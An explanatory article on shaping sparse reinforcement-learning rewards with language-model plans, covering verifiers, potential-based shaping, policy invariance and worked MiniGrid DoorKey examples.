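# Shaping reinforcement learning rewards with language model plans, and when the plans need a verifier

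## What problem does reward shaping solve, and what can a language model add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. Some tasks give a reward only when they are finished, so the program gets no sign of progress until it first succeeds. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. People have mostly written these by hand, but in recent years researchers have also used large language models, often by asking the model for a plan of the task and then rewarding the program for following it. Language models make mistakes in plans, so whoever uses a plan has to decide whether to check it before training starts.

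### Agents, policies and values

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

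The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a reason to take the shorter route.

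The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. In another of Murphy's examples, the agent stands in a corridor of three cells, with an exit at one end that gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the cell beside the exit has value 1, the next one 0.9 and the farthest 0.81. An agent that knew these values could reach the exit by always moving to the neighboring cell with the higher value. At the start of training, the agent has to estimate them from the rewards it receives, and until it receives one, it can't tell which cells are better.

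### A room with a key, a door and a goal

DoorKey is a small test task that shows how long this can take. A wall divides a grid room in two, and the agent must pick up a key, unlock the door in the wall and walk to a goal square on the far side. It sees only the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it. The task belongs to MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built for *BabyAI*, their platform for measuring how much data an agent needs to learn to follow instructions.

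The *Door Key* page in the Farama Foundation's official MiniGrid documentation lists seven actions, five of which are useful in this task: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. An agent gets 0 if it fails and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) if it succeeds, so a quick success earns close to 1 and one that uses nearly all the allowed steps earns close to 0.1. The agent earns nothing for picking up the key or opening the door.

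A sparse reward is zero at every step except the one that finishes the task. Suppose that success needs ten particular actions in a row and the agent picks each action at random from five options. Its chance of success on any one try is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in 9.8 million. Each further action that the task requires divides that chance by five, so at twenty actions it is about one in 95 trillion.

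The real DoorKey is easier than this, because many routes lead to the goal and the agent can wander for a while before its time runs out. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train agents on the plain sparse reward for 3,000 episodes (attempts at the task). The agents ended up succeeding 99.8% of the time in the five-by-five room but only 2.3% of the time in the eight-by-eight room, which has the same rules. So a sparse reward does little harm while the agent still finds it by chance now and then, but it becomes a problem when the reward is too far away for the training budget. Those budgets can be large, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report that such learning methods need millions of reward queries. Shaping aims to improve sample efficiency, which means reducing the number of interactions an agent needs to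 reach a given performance.

### What shaping adds, and what it costs to write by hand

In the ten-action version, we can add a small reward for picking up the key, which takes four actions, and another for opening the door, which takes three more. The last three actions lead to the goal. A random search now has to get four actions right (one chance in 625), then three (one in 125), then another three (one in 125). If the agent keeps what it has learned on each stretch, it needs on the order of 875 tries instead of 9.8 million. No real agent learns this neatly, but the gain comes from no longer having to multiply the odds of the separate stretches.

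Wang and colleagues describe the usual method of reward shaping as adding a bonus for reaching a subgoal, an intermediate condition such as holding a key. They give +0.2 for picking up the key as a typical example. The designer has to know the task well enough to choose the subgoals, and then has to tune the size of each bonus.

Reward shaping is easy to get wrong. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between a bare success signal, which specifies the task correctly but may be too sparse to learn from, and added reward terms, which speed up learning but may lead the agent to pursue a different goal.

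In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then asked 30 experts to design a reward for a small grid world in which the agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. 68% tailored the reward too closely to the learning algorithm or settings they were using. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended behaviour. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experts' tendency to grade each situation as good or bad on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up the grades over time. A modest reward that the agent can collect many times may then outweigh the reward for the task itself.

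All this was for one simple task. For longer tasks, the designer also has to identify the subtasks, account for the agent undoing one it had finished, and make the reward work when the objects change (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*). The designer has to redo much of the work for each new task.

### What a language model can supply

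An agent in DoorKey must learn from scratch that keys open doors. A language model has already learned this from its training text and can pass the information on in several forms.

| Form | What the model might write for DoorKey | How it guides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action-level plan | Turn left, forward, forward, pick up, … | Reward for taking the planned action in the planned state |
| Subgoal plan | Pick up key, open door, reach goal | Reward for reaching each subgoal |
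| Score for each state | 0.1 at the start, 0.5 with the key in hand | Reward when the score rises |
| Reward code | A program that pays 0.2 when the agent first holds the key | The program computes the shaping reward at every step |
| Advice on actions | Next to the door, only turn or toggle | Fewer actions to choose from, or some made likelier |

To write an action-level plan, the model has to work out from a text description where the agent is, which way it faces and how each turn changes its direction. The resulting plan guides the agent at almost every step. Writing a subgoal plan requires little more than knowing that the key comes before the door, but the agent then has to find its own way between subgoals.

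A language model can score states without producing an explicit sequence of moves. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model rate each described state between 0 and 1 for progress towards the current subgoal. The rating serves as a potential, a number for how promising a state is, and the agent's extra reward depends on how the potential changes from one state to the next. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a progress function as a potential, and combines it with a breakdown of the task into parts. Murphy describes a less direct system, Motif, in which the language model only judges which of two captions from the dungeon game NetHack describes the better situation. A separate model then learns a reward from many such judgements.

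Reward code is the most flexible form. In Wang and colleagues' version, the language model writes a Python function that reads facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying, and returns a reward. The function can contain nearly anything, including mistakes that no syntax check will find. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one round of Eureka, a well-known system of this type, on a simulated robot that had to press a button. All eight reward functions the language model wrote passed the initial check, but the robot's success rate after training ranged from 0% to 89% depending on the function used.

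Advice on actions influences the agent's choices directly, without changing the reward. Potteiger and colleagues combine it with shaping by having their language model also write action masks, which list the actions the agent may take at each stage. For example, the agent may turn or move forward on the way to a door, and turn or toggle once beside it. A mask reduces the number of actions the agent has to explore, but if it omits a necessary action, the agent can't complete the task while the mask applies.

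The case for checking is easiest to examine with plans of either kind, because one can compare each step with the rules of the environment before any training. Faults in scores and reward code often appear only after an agent has trained on them. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) tested whether plans from off-the-shelf language models can make a reinforcement learning agent more sample-efficient, and whether checking the plans first helps. They tried action-level plans in three small grid tasks, including DoorKey, and subgoal plans in three longer ones.

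### Where errors enter, and what a verifier checks

The plan itself may be wrong. It may put the door before the key, leave out the key, or send the agent into a wall.

A correct plan can still fail if the agent gets no credit for carrying it out. A subgoal plan needs a completion detector, which decides during training whether the agent has reached the current subgoal. The detector may be a hand-written rule, a trained classifier or another call to a language model. When Hounwanou and colleagues ran their system on a six-by-six DoorKey room, they found that the wording of the language model's plans did not match the detector's vocabulary, a problem that can affect even sensible plans.

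The remaining source of error is the calculation that turns the plan and the detector's output into rewards. Suppose the plan and the detector are both correct, and the agent receives a bonus every time the door opens. The agent can then collect the bonus repeatedly by closing and reopening the door, and checking the plan more carefully would not prevent this.

Errors also differ in their effects. Hounwanou and colleagues distinguish whether the agent learns the right policy from whether it learns faster than it would have without help, two questions that people often confuse. Bad guidance might leave the final policy unchanged but still waste a lot of training.

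A verifier is a procedure outside the language model that tests a plan before the agent trains on it. It needs either a simulator or a domain model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes. In a domain model of DoorKey, opening the door requires holding the key and leaves the door open. The verifier that Bhambri and colleagues built for action-level plans checks one step at a time. If the agent has the key and faces the closed door, the verifier computes that the agent can turn left, turn right or toggle. If the language model proposes moving forward, the verifier rejects the step and sends a back-prompt, a new prompt that names the rejected action and asks for a different one. For subgoal plans, the verifier only needs to confirm that each subgoal is written in the correct form and that the subgoals are in a workable order.

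Potteiger and colleagues instead check the logical formulas that decide when a subtask is complete. They use a solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical constraints. Given a symbolic model of the environment, the solver looks for a sequence of states in which a formula gives the wrong answer. Any such sequence goes back to the language model as a counterexample. To interpret the word "verified", readers therefore need to know which part was checked and against what.

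The conditions the plan had to satisfy matter just as much. A plan is executable if the environment allows each step when the agent gets to it. A complete plan also reaches the goal, while a partial plan gets only part of the way there. "Pick up key, open door" is executable but partial. Four left turns are executable anywhere in the room but leave the agent where it began. Bhambri and colleagues found that, with their step-by-step verifier, the language model sometimes repeated permitted actions until it ran out of queries, without reaching the goal. To rule out such a plan, a verifier has to follow it to the end and check whether the agent is on the goal square.

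## How is a plan turned into rewards?

A plan is text, whereas a learning algorithm such as PPO works only with states, actions and rewards. Before a plan can help, a program has to convert it into numbers. Bhambri, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Model-based Search*, the first version of *Extracting Heuristics*, do this in five steps. They simplify the task, ask the language model for a plan that solves the simple version, and use the plan to assign potentials. The agent then acts in the real task and stores each transition, meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state. As the fourth step, a program goes through these records and replaces each stored reward r with

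r' = r + F

where F is the shaping reward that follows from the potentials. The fifth step is ordinary training on the changed records.

In this method, the language model produces its plan before the agent starts training. The agent receives rewards based on the plan but not the plan itself. For the five-by-five DoorKey room, Bhambri and colleagues gave the model up to 30 steps to reach the goal and up to ten back-prompts at each step, so planning took at most a few hundred queries. The agent then trained on the real task for a million steps without any further queries.

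Since the program edits stored records, the records can come from any source. In *STO-RL*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train agents entirely on existing datasets. Their language model writes an ordered list of subgoals and a function that assigns every state to a stage of that list. A program then uses the stages to recompute the reward of every transition in the dataset.

### Simplifying the task

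The language model can write an action-level plan for a deterministic simplification of the agent's task, instead of solving the task itself. In the real task, an action may not have its usual effect because of chance. The simplification keeps the states, the reward and the agent's own actions, but gives each action one fixed outcome, so "turn left" always turns the agent left. Each step of the plan corresponds to a state and an action that the agent may meet in training.

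Such a plan will often fail if the agent simply carries it out. If each action works nine times out of ten, an agent completes 11 planned actions without a failure only about 31% of the time. The plan is still useful for shaping because the rewards are for single steps, so an agent that slips can earn them again once it returns to a state on the plan.

The hierarchical simplification goes further and drops positions and turns altogether. It describes the task by facts that are either true or false, such as "the agent has the key". The usual way to write this down is STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, give a compact definition. A task consists of a set of facts, a set of actions, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. Each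 action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If the preconditions hold, then

new facts = (old facts − deleted facts) + added facts

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard file format for describing actions and the facts they change. Opening the door in DoorKey, for example, adds the fact "door open". A language model given a PDDL file can answer with a subgoal plan, in which every step brings about a new fact. The language model contributes only the plan, since researchers were already turning STRIPS plans into potentials in 2008.

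However, the agent's environment doesn't return facts; in MiniGrid, it returns codes for the objects in the agent's view. The method therefore needs a function that takes a state and a fact and returns 1 if the fact is true in that state and 0 otherwise. Guan and colleagues assume that this function exists and note that in practice one can train a classifier for each fact. Any mistake this function makes directly affects the reward.

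The description of the task may also be wrong. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with Household, a task in which a robot has to pick up a key, recharge its battery and get through a locked door. A person describing the task might forget that only one of the several keys in the house fits. They might also not know that the battery runs down or that the door closes behind the robot. Guan and colleagues' method requires fairly little of the description. The goal facts must be true only in states where the robot has succeeded, and at least one successful run must reach the facts in the order that some plan gives.

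Even the order of the steps is easy to get wrong. In Guan and colleagues' version of the Household task, the robot charges before it opens the door. In the PDDL file that Bhambri and colleagues gave their language model for their own Household task, the robot can charge only after opening the door. A correct plan for one version fails in the other. A language model that reasons correctly can still produce a bad plan if the file doesn't match the environment.

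### Rewards from a list of subgoals

With a subgoal plan, the potential Φ(s) is the number of subgoals the agent has reached, and the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action and s' is the state after it. One of the DoorKey rooms from Bhambri and colleagues' prompts is small enough to work through by hand. Its outer walls enclose nine cells:

```
unseen   door   unseen
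key      wall   unseen
agent    wall   goal
```

The agent starts in the bottom left corner, facing left. The shortest solution takes 11 actions. The agent turns right and picks up the key as its second action. It moves forward twice, turns right and opens the door as its sixth. Then it moves forward twice, turns right and moves forward twice more to reach the goal.

Suppose the plan lists the key and the door, and γ is 0.99. The potential is 0 at the start, 1 once the agent has the key and 2 once the door is open. It goes back to 0 when the episode ends. The last column of the table shows the sum of the rewards in each row, after multiplying each reward by 0.99 once for every earlier action.

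| Actions | What the agent does | Shaping reward for each action | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns towards the key | 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Picks up the key | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| 3 to 5 | Walks to the door and turns | 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 | −0.0291 |
| 6 | Opens the door | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 | 0.9320 |
| 7 to 10 | Walks towards the goal | 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 | −0.0742 |
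| 11 | Reaches the goal | 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.8088 |
| All | | | 0.0000 |

The total is zero because each potential is added once and subtracted once. The agent gets a shaping reward of 0.99 at its second action, long before it has found the goal, and a negative shaping reward at the end cancels everything it gained from shaping.

An agent still does better by reaching the goal, despite the shaping reward of −2 on the last action. Bhambri and colleagues allow 100 steps, so the task itself gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 11 ÷ 100 = 0.901, and the last action earns −1.099 in all. An agent that opens the door and then wanders forever loses 0.02 at every step, which adds up to 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2 after discounting. Both agents therefore lose 2 in shaping rewards, but only the one that reaches the goal gets the 0.901.

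The program has to count the subgoals the agent has reached so far, even if some are no longer true. In the Household file, opening the door deletes the fact that the robot holds the key. If the potential counted only current facts, it would be 1 both before and after the door opened, so the robot would get −0.01 for opening the door instead of 0.98. The program must therefore record that the robot once had the key, and this record becomes part of the state.

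Another choice is whether the order of the subgoals should matter. Bhambri and colleagues also use a task modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent needs a plank and a stick to build a ladder. It makes them from separate pieces of wood and can start with either. A plain count of completed subgoals rewards whichever it makes first. Hounwanou and colleagues instead track one current subgoal and advance only when the completion detector confirms that the agent has reached it. If the plan listed the plank first, an agent that began with the stick would get no credit for it at the time.

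The pointer lets Hounwanou and colleagues reward progress between subgoals, since their potential is the language model's progress score multiplied by a constant. They score the states before and after each action against the subgoal that was current when the agent acted. If the scores are good, the agent gets some reward for each step towards the key, and not just for picking it up. The agent also receives the current subgoal as an input, encoded as 384 numbers. The language model writes a new plan at regular intervals, and whenever the agent has spent too long on one subgoal. The system therefore needs the language model while the agent is acting, whereas Bhambri and colleagues need it only beforehand.

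Gu and colleagues include time in the potential, which they define as −(t/T) × (1/k), where t is the current step, T is the number of steps allowed and k is the stage the agent has reached. The potential falls more slowly at later stages, so an agent that falls behind has more and more to gain from catching up as the episode goes on. With 100 steps allowed, an agent that moves from stage 1 to stage 2 at step 2 gets about 0.01 more than one that stays at stage 1. At step 50, the difference is about 0.25.

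### Rewards from a list of actions

An action-level plan recommends a particular action in a particular state, so the potential belongs to the pair. Bhambri and colleagues use a formula called look-back advice:

F = Φ(s_t, a_t) − γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Here s_t and a_t are the current state and action, and s_{t−1} and a_{t−1} are the previous ones. At the first step there is no previous pair, so the second term is zero.

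Suppose we give the first ten planned pairs in the DoorKey room potentials of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and every other pair a potential of 0. The eleventh planned pair also gets 0, because it ends the episode. The reward is 0.1 for the first planned action and 0.2 − 0.1 ÷ 0.99 = 0.099 for the second, and it shrinks slowly to 0.091 for the tenth. The reward for the eleventh is −1.01, which cancels all the rewards the agent has received.

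If the agent leaves the plan after four actions, the deduction comes early. Its next action earns 0 − 0.4 ÷ 0.99 = −0.404, whereas the planned action would have earned 0.096. The difference, 0.5, is the potential of the fifth planned pair. In general, the potential of a planned pair is the immediate advantage of following the plan at that point. When potentials rise along the plan, the incentive to follow it is therefore strongest near the end.

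There is also a look-ahead formula, γΦ(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t, a_t), which is closer to the one for subgoals. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) points out that when its shaping rewards are added up from the current step onwards, nearly everything cancels and −Φ(s_t, a_t) remains. The recommended action then looks worse than the others by exactly its potential, so the learning algorithm has to add the potential back. With look-back advice, the remainder is −γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which depends on the action the agent has already taken and is the same for every action it could take now.

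Look-ahead advice also needs the agent's next action, which the agent may not have chosen yet. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as a reason look-back advice could perform better. It also shows that look-back advice leaves the policy update of advantage actor-critic (A2C) unchanged on average. Bhambri and colleagues train with two algorithms, A2C and PPO.

In the first version of their work, Bhambri and colleagues rewarded the agent directly for each planned pair, with rewards that rose evenly along the plan and added up to 1. They also tried equal rewards of 1/n for each action in a plan of n steps, but PPO did significantly worse with these in the five-by-five DoorKey room. With either kind of direct reward, an agent that turns towards the key, turns away and turns back collects the reward for the same planned action twice. Look-back advice avoids this because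 the agent loses the first reward when it turns away.

### When the plan stops early

A partial subgoal plan is still quite useful. If it lists only the key, the potential rises to 1 when the agent picks up the key and stays there until the end. The agent gets a reward of 0.99 for picking up the key, from any side and by any route. It then has to find the door and the goal without help from the plan.

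In the simplified ten-action task, rewards for both the key and the door cut a random search from about 9.8 million tries to 875. A reward for the key alone cuts it to about 16,000 (625 tries for the first four actions plus 15,625 for the other six), so that one subgoal provides most of the gain in this idealised calculation.

A partial action-level plan can stop at any point. In a larger room, for example, the key might be ten actions away and the plan might cover only the first six. The agent would then earn rewards for walking to an ordinary patch of floor, lose them on its next action even if that action is correct, and get no further guidance from the plan. If the plan had included picking up the key, the agent would at least have ended up with something it needs.

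The rewards also cover very little of the room. If the agent's side measures three cells by six and the key occupies one cell, the agent can be in any of 17 cells, facing any of four directions, which makes 68 situations before it has the key. With five useful actions in each, there are 340 pairs of state and action, and a six-action plan covers six of them. An agent that approaches the key from elsewhere in the room may never match a step of the plan, though it would still get the reward for the key.

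### How dense the rewards are, and what the prompt has to contain

A complete plan makes rewarding individual actions more attractive. In the 11-action solution, the action-level plan gives a positive reward at ten steps, and the subgoal plan at only two. In a big room, the agent may take a long time to reach the first of these two. But the action-level plan fits only one room layout. Bhambri and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the layout stayed the same in every episode of a run. If the key and the door moved, the agent would need a new list of actions, while the subgoal plan "pick up key, open door" would still be correct.

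An action-level plan also needs a prompt with more information. Bhambri and colleagues build their prompt from a description of the task and the allowed actions, a description of the current maze, and a question about the next action. A program rewrites the maze description after every move. It writes the maze as rows of words, like the layout above, and adds the direction the agent is facing.

That description is hard for the language model to use. The shortest route crosses three cells labeled "unseen", and the model has to guess that the agent can walk there. In the example that Bhambri and colleagues print, the model's first answer was to pick up the key, although the agent was facing left and the key was above it. They acknowledge that finding a good text description takes engineering effort and that a new environment may need a new description.

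*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) shows how much the wording matters. Martorell asked Llama 3 models of several sizes to steer an agent to a goal in an empty five-by-five grid, and described the same positions as coordinates, as a drawn grid or in prose. The model with 8 billion parameters reached the goal in 66% of trials with coordinates in JSON, a structured data format, but in at most 30% with any drawn grid or prose description. The 90-billion-parameter model reached it in 98% with coordinates, and the two largest models stayed above 74% with every format. Rows of words, the format in Bhambri and colleagues' prompt, were among the weaker formats. Martorell's task was also easier than DoorKey, because the agent could move up, down, left or right without turning first.

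Newer systems have much less trouble with text grids. In *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a plain language-model agent scored too high on four of five BabyAI text tasks to leave room for measuring improvement. The fifth task was to pick up an object and then go to a goal. These agents see the result of each action before choosing the next, so the scores don't measure how often a model could write out the whole route in advance.

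The prompt for a subgoal plan doesn't need a map. Bhambri and colleagues give the language model the PDDL file and ask for the next action, and the model only has to work out which preconditions hold. Someone has to write the file and the function that recognises its facts in the game, but only once for each kind of task. They can then use the same file and function for every layout that follows the same rules.

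## Can a wrong plan change what the agent finally learns?

A faulty plan gives the agent misleading rewards throughout training. If those rewards are differences of potentials, and the program computes them correctly, they still don't change which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this property, called policy invariance, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). A short version of the proof needs only addition, and it shows which programming mistakes would let a wrong plan change the outcome.

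### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. For each move it gets the task's own reward plus the shaping reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s). After discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times multiplied by γ, so it drops out. The same happens to every later state except the last. If G is the return from the task's own rewards and G' is the return with shaping, then after T steps

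G' = G − Φ(s₀) + γ^T Φ(s_T)

In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks toward zero as long as the potentials are bounded. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1,000, it falls to about 0.000002 after 2,000 steps. In a task that ends, the program has to remove the term by giving the final state a potential of zero.

That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping adds this constant to the return of every run from that state, and therefore to the average return of every policy, even if the environment is random. The same argument applies from any later state s. Shaping lowers the value of every action there by Φ(s), so the best action remains the best even if Φ is badly chosen.

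We can test an absurd potential in Murphy's three-cell corridor, which has an exit worth 1 at one end and γ = 0.9. The cell farthest from the exit gets a potential of 100, the middle cell 0, and the cell beside the exit −100. The agent starts in the middle, and we also let it stand still.

| What the agent does | Shaping reward for each action | Discounted sum of shaping | Return from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
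| Walks straight to the exit | −90, +100 | −90 + 90 = 0 | 0.9 |
| Goes to the far cell, then to the exit | +90, −100, −90, +100 | 90 − 90 − 72.9 + 72.9 = 0 | 0.729 |
| Goes to the far cell and stays there | +90, then −10 at every step | 90 − 90 = 0 | 0 |

The agent gets a reward of 90 for its first step in the wrong direction. If it turns round, it loses that gain at once. If it stays, it loses the gain gradually, because it gets a reward of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 for each step it remains in a state with potential 100. The gain is lost either way, so walking straight to the exit is still the best policy.

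In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) points out that the constant shift applies to every policy, not just the best one. This matters because trained agents are rarely perfect. If a policy's return is 0.01 below the best possible with shaping, it is also 0.01 below the best possible on the original task.

### What happens with plain bonuses

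A plain bonus has no matching deduction. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the bonus on the way towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

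Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of states without discounting. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. After more than 100 such pairs, it has earned more than the reward for reaching the goal, and it can keep going. If the designer instead gives the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives -4. Going forward and back gives a total of -2, the same as before shaping.

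Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward for moving between states can make a worse policy earn the most reward. A plain bonus may still be safe in a particular task, but the designer has to show why it is safe there.

Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, do this for bonuses in BabyAI. Their agent gets a bonus λ for completing a simple instruction, such as "go to the red ball", that seems relevant to its larger task. They pay for each instruction at most once per episode, which rules out circling. If the agent completes the larger task, they subtract all its bonuses at the last step. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, so λ must be small enough that no failure earns more than an optimal success:

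λ < γ^H r_H ÷ n

Here H is the number of steps allowed, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last step, and n is the number of simple instructions. In one of their rooms, H is 128, n is 36, and the task's rewards range from 2 for success at the last step to nearly 20 for an early success. If γ is 0.99, the bound is about 0.015.

That is a very cautious bonus, and Mirchandani and colleagues note that a designer who knows more about the task can justify a larger one. They could also have subtracted the bonuses after failures, which is equivalent to setting the final potential to zero. They chose not to because every failed episode would then have a return of zero, which they expected to reduce the gain in sample efficiency.

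### A missing discount factor

For subgoal plans, Bhambri and colleagues print the shaping reward as Φ(s') − Φ(s), without γ, although their agents train with γ = 0.99. Suppose the potential is 1 while a door is open and 0 while it is closed, and the agent can close the door again. Opening it earns 1, and closing it at the next step earns −1, which contributes −0.99 after discounting. The agent therefore gains 0.01 by returning to where it began. With the correct formula, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), opening the door earns 0.99, closing it again contributes −0.99, and the total is 0.

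The general effect becomes clear from adding up the printed formula over a long run. The potentials no longer cancel, and the sum is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

In effect, the agent receives a reward of 0.01 for each subgoal at every step where that subgoal counts as reached. Repeatedly opening and closing the door earns reward because the door is open half the time, but leaving it open earns more.

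There is no loop if the agent can't undo a subgoal. In the three tasks for which Bhambri and colleagues use subgoal plans, the agent can only move up, down, left and right, so it can't drop a key and pick it up again. Their code may also differ from the printed formula. They also leave γ out of the formula for action-level plans when they first print it, but include it in the version they describe for their experiments, so the omission may just be shorthand.

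Even with permanent subgoals, the printed formula doesn't protect the agent from a wrong plan, because it becomes a bonus of 1 for each subgoal. Suppose the agent could reach a goal worth 1 on its 20th action, but the plan first sends it to fetch an object it doesn't need. It then reaches the object on the 20th action and the goal on the 40th. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83. The detour is worth 0.83 for the object and 0.68 for the goal, or 1.50 in total, so the best policy now includes fetching the unneeded object. With the correct formula and a potential of zero at the end, the detour is worth only 0.68.

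### Potentials at the end of an episode

Murphy's corridor has a second exit at the other end, which gives no reward. Suppose a bad plan assigns this dead end a potential of 5 and every other state 0. From the middle cell, the agent can reach either exit in two steps. If the program leaves the dead end's potential in place, walking there gives a return of 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, compared with 0.9 for the proper exit, because the episode ends before a later step can subtract the bonus. Setting the potential of both exits to zero makes the proper exit the better choice again.

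Time limits make this mistake easy to overlook. In the small DoorKey room with a limit of 100 steps, a plan might have three subgoals before the goal: pick up the key, reach the door, and open the door. The program sets the potential to zero when the agent reaches the goal, but not when time runs out. An agent that reaches the goal on its 11th action gets a return of 0.901 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.81, while one that completes the three subgoals and then waits for the time limit gets 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1.10. The best policy is therefore to stay away from the goal, even though the plan is correct.

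The remedy depends on how the learning algorithm treats a time limit. If it treats the limit as a real end, after which the agent receives no more reward, the last state's potential has to be zero. Some algorithms instead treat the limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received afterwards. That estimate already subtracts the last state's potential, so also setting the potential to zero would subtract it twice.

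Setting the final potential to zero doesn't fix a formula without γ, and it makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent has reached four subgoals and is one step from a goal worth 1. Under Φ(s') − Φ(s), finishing earns 1 − 4 = −3 and standing still earns 0, so the agent should never finish. Under the correct formula, standing still also loses 4 in the long run, so finishing is better by exactly 1.

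### Potentials that change during training

The cancellation also requires each state to have the same potential when the agent leaves as when it arrived. Replanning while the agent acts can break this condition. For example, the agent might walk to a cell that has a potential of 1 under the old plan, and a new plan might lower that potential to 0 before the agent moves on. The agent received γ × 1 for arriving, but leaving now subtracts 0 instead of 1.

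To repair this, the program has to use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters:

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t)

where Φ_t is the potential in force at step t. Whatever number the program adds on arrival, it subtracts on departure, so the sum cancels even if the potential changes at every step. The program must remember the number it used rather than compute it afresh. This is particularly important when the number comes from a language model, which may give the same state two different scores if asked twice.

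If a program shaped half of its stored records under one plan and half under another, the rewards come from two different potentials, and a learner that mixes them will estimate values that are correct for neither. The program can avoid this by recomputing all the shaping rewards whenever the plan changes. Bhambri and colleagues don't have this problem because their plan stays fixed.

A related case is intrinsic motivation, where the agent gets extra rewards that do not come from the task. For example, it may be rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, with the reward usually fading as they become familiar. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted such rewards into a potential-based form and tested it in DoorKey and Cliff Walking, another small grid task. The conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy, and training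 was sometimes faster. This suggests that the choice of reward formula can affect what the agent learns even in small tasks like these.

### Action-level plans depend on the learner

For action-level plans, Bhambri and colleagues use look-back advice from a 2003 paper by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan. Over a whole episode, its terms cancel as they do for states, and nothing is left over if the last state-action pair has zero potential.

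The difficulty arises mid-episode, when the deduction for the previous pair is still to come and the agent may have no record of that pair. For example, it might reach the same cell either by following the plan, with a previous potential of 0.5, or from elsewhere, with a previous potential of 0. Its remaining return is lower by 0.5 ÷ 0.99 = 0.505 after the first route than after the second.

This does no harm to a learner that uses only data from its current policy, provided that the policy chooses actions based on the present state. The two routes then occur in the same proportions whether the agent turns left or right, so both actions lose the same amount on average and their ranking doesn't change. Bhambri and colleagues use look-back advice with A2C and PPO, which learn from recent data of this kind.

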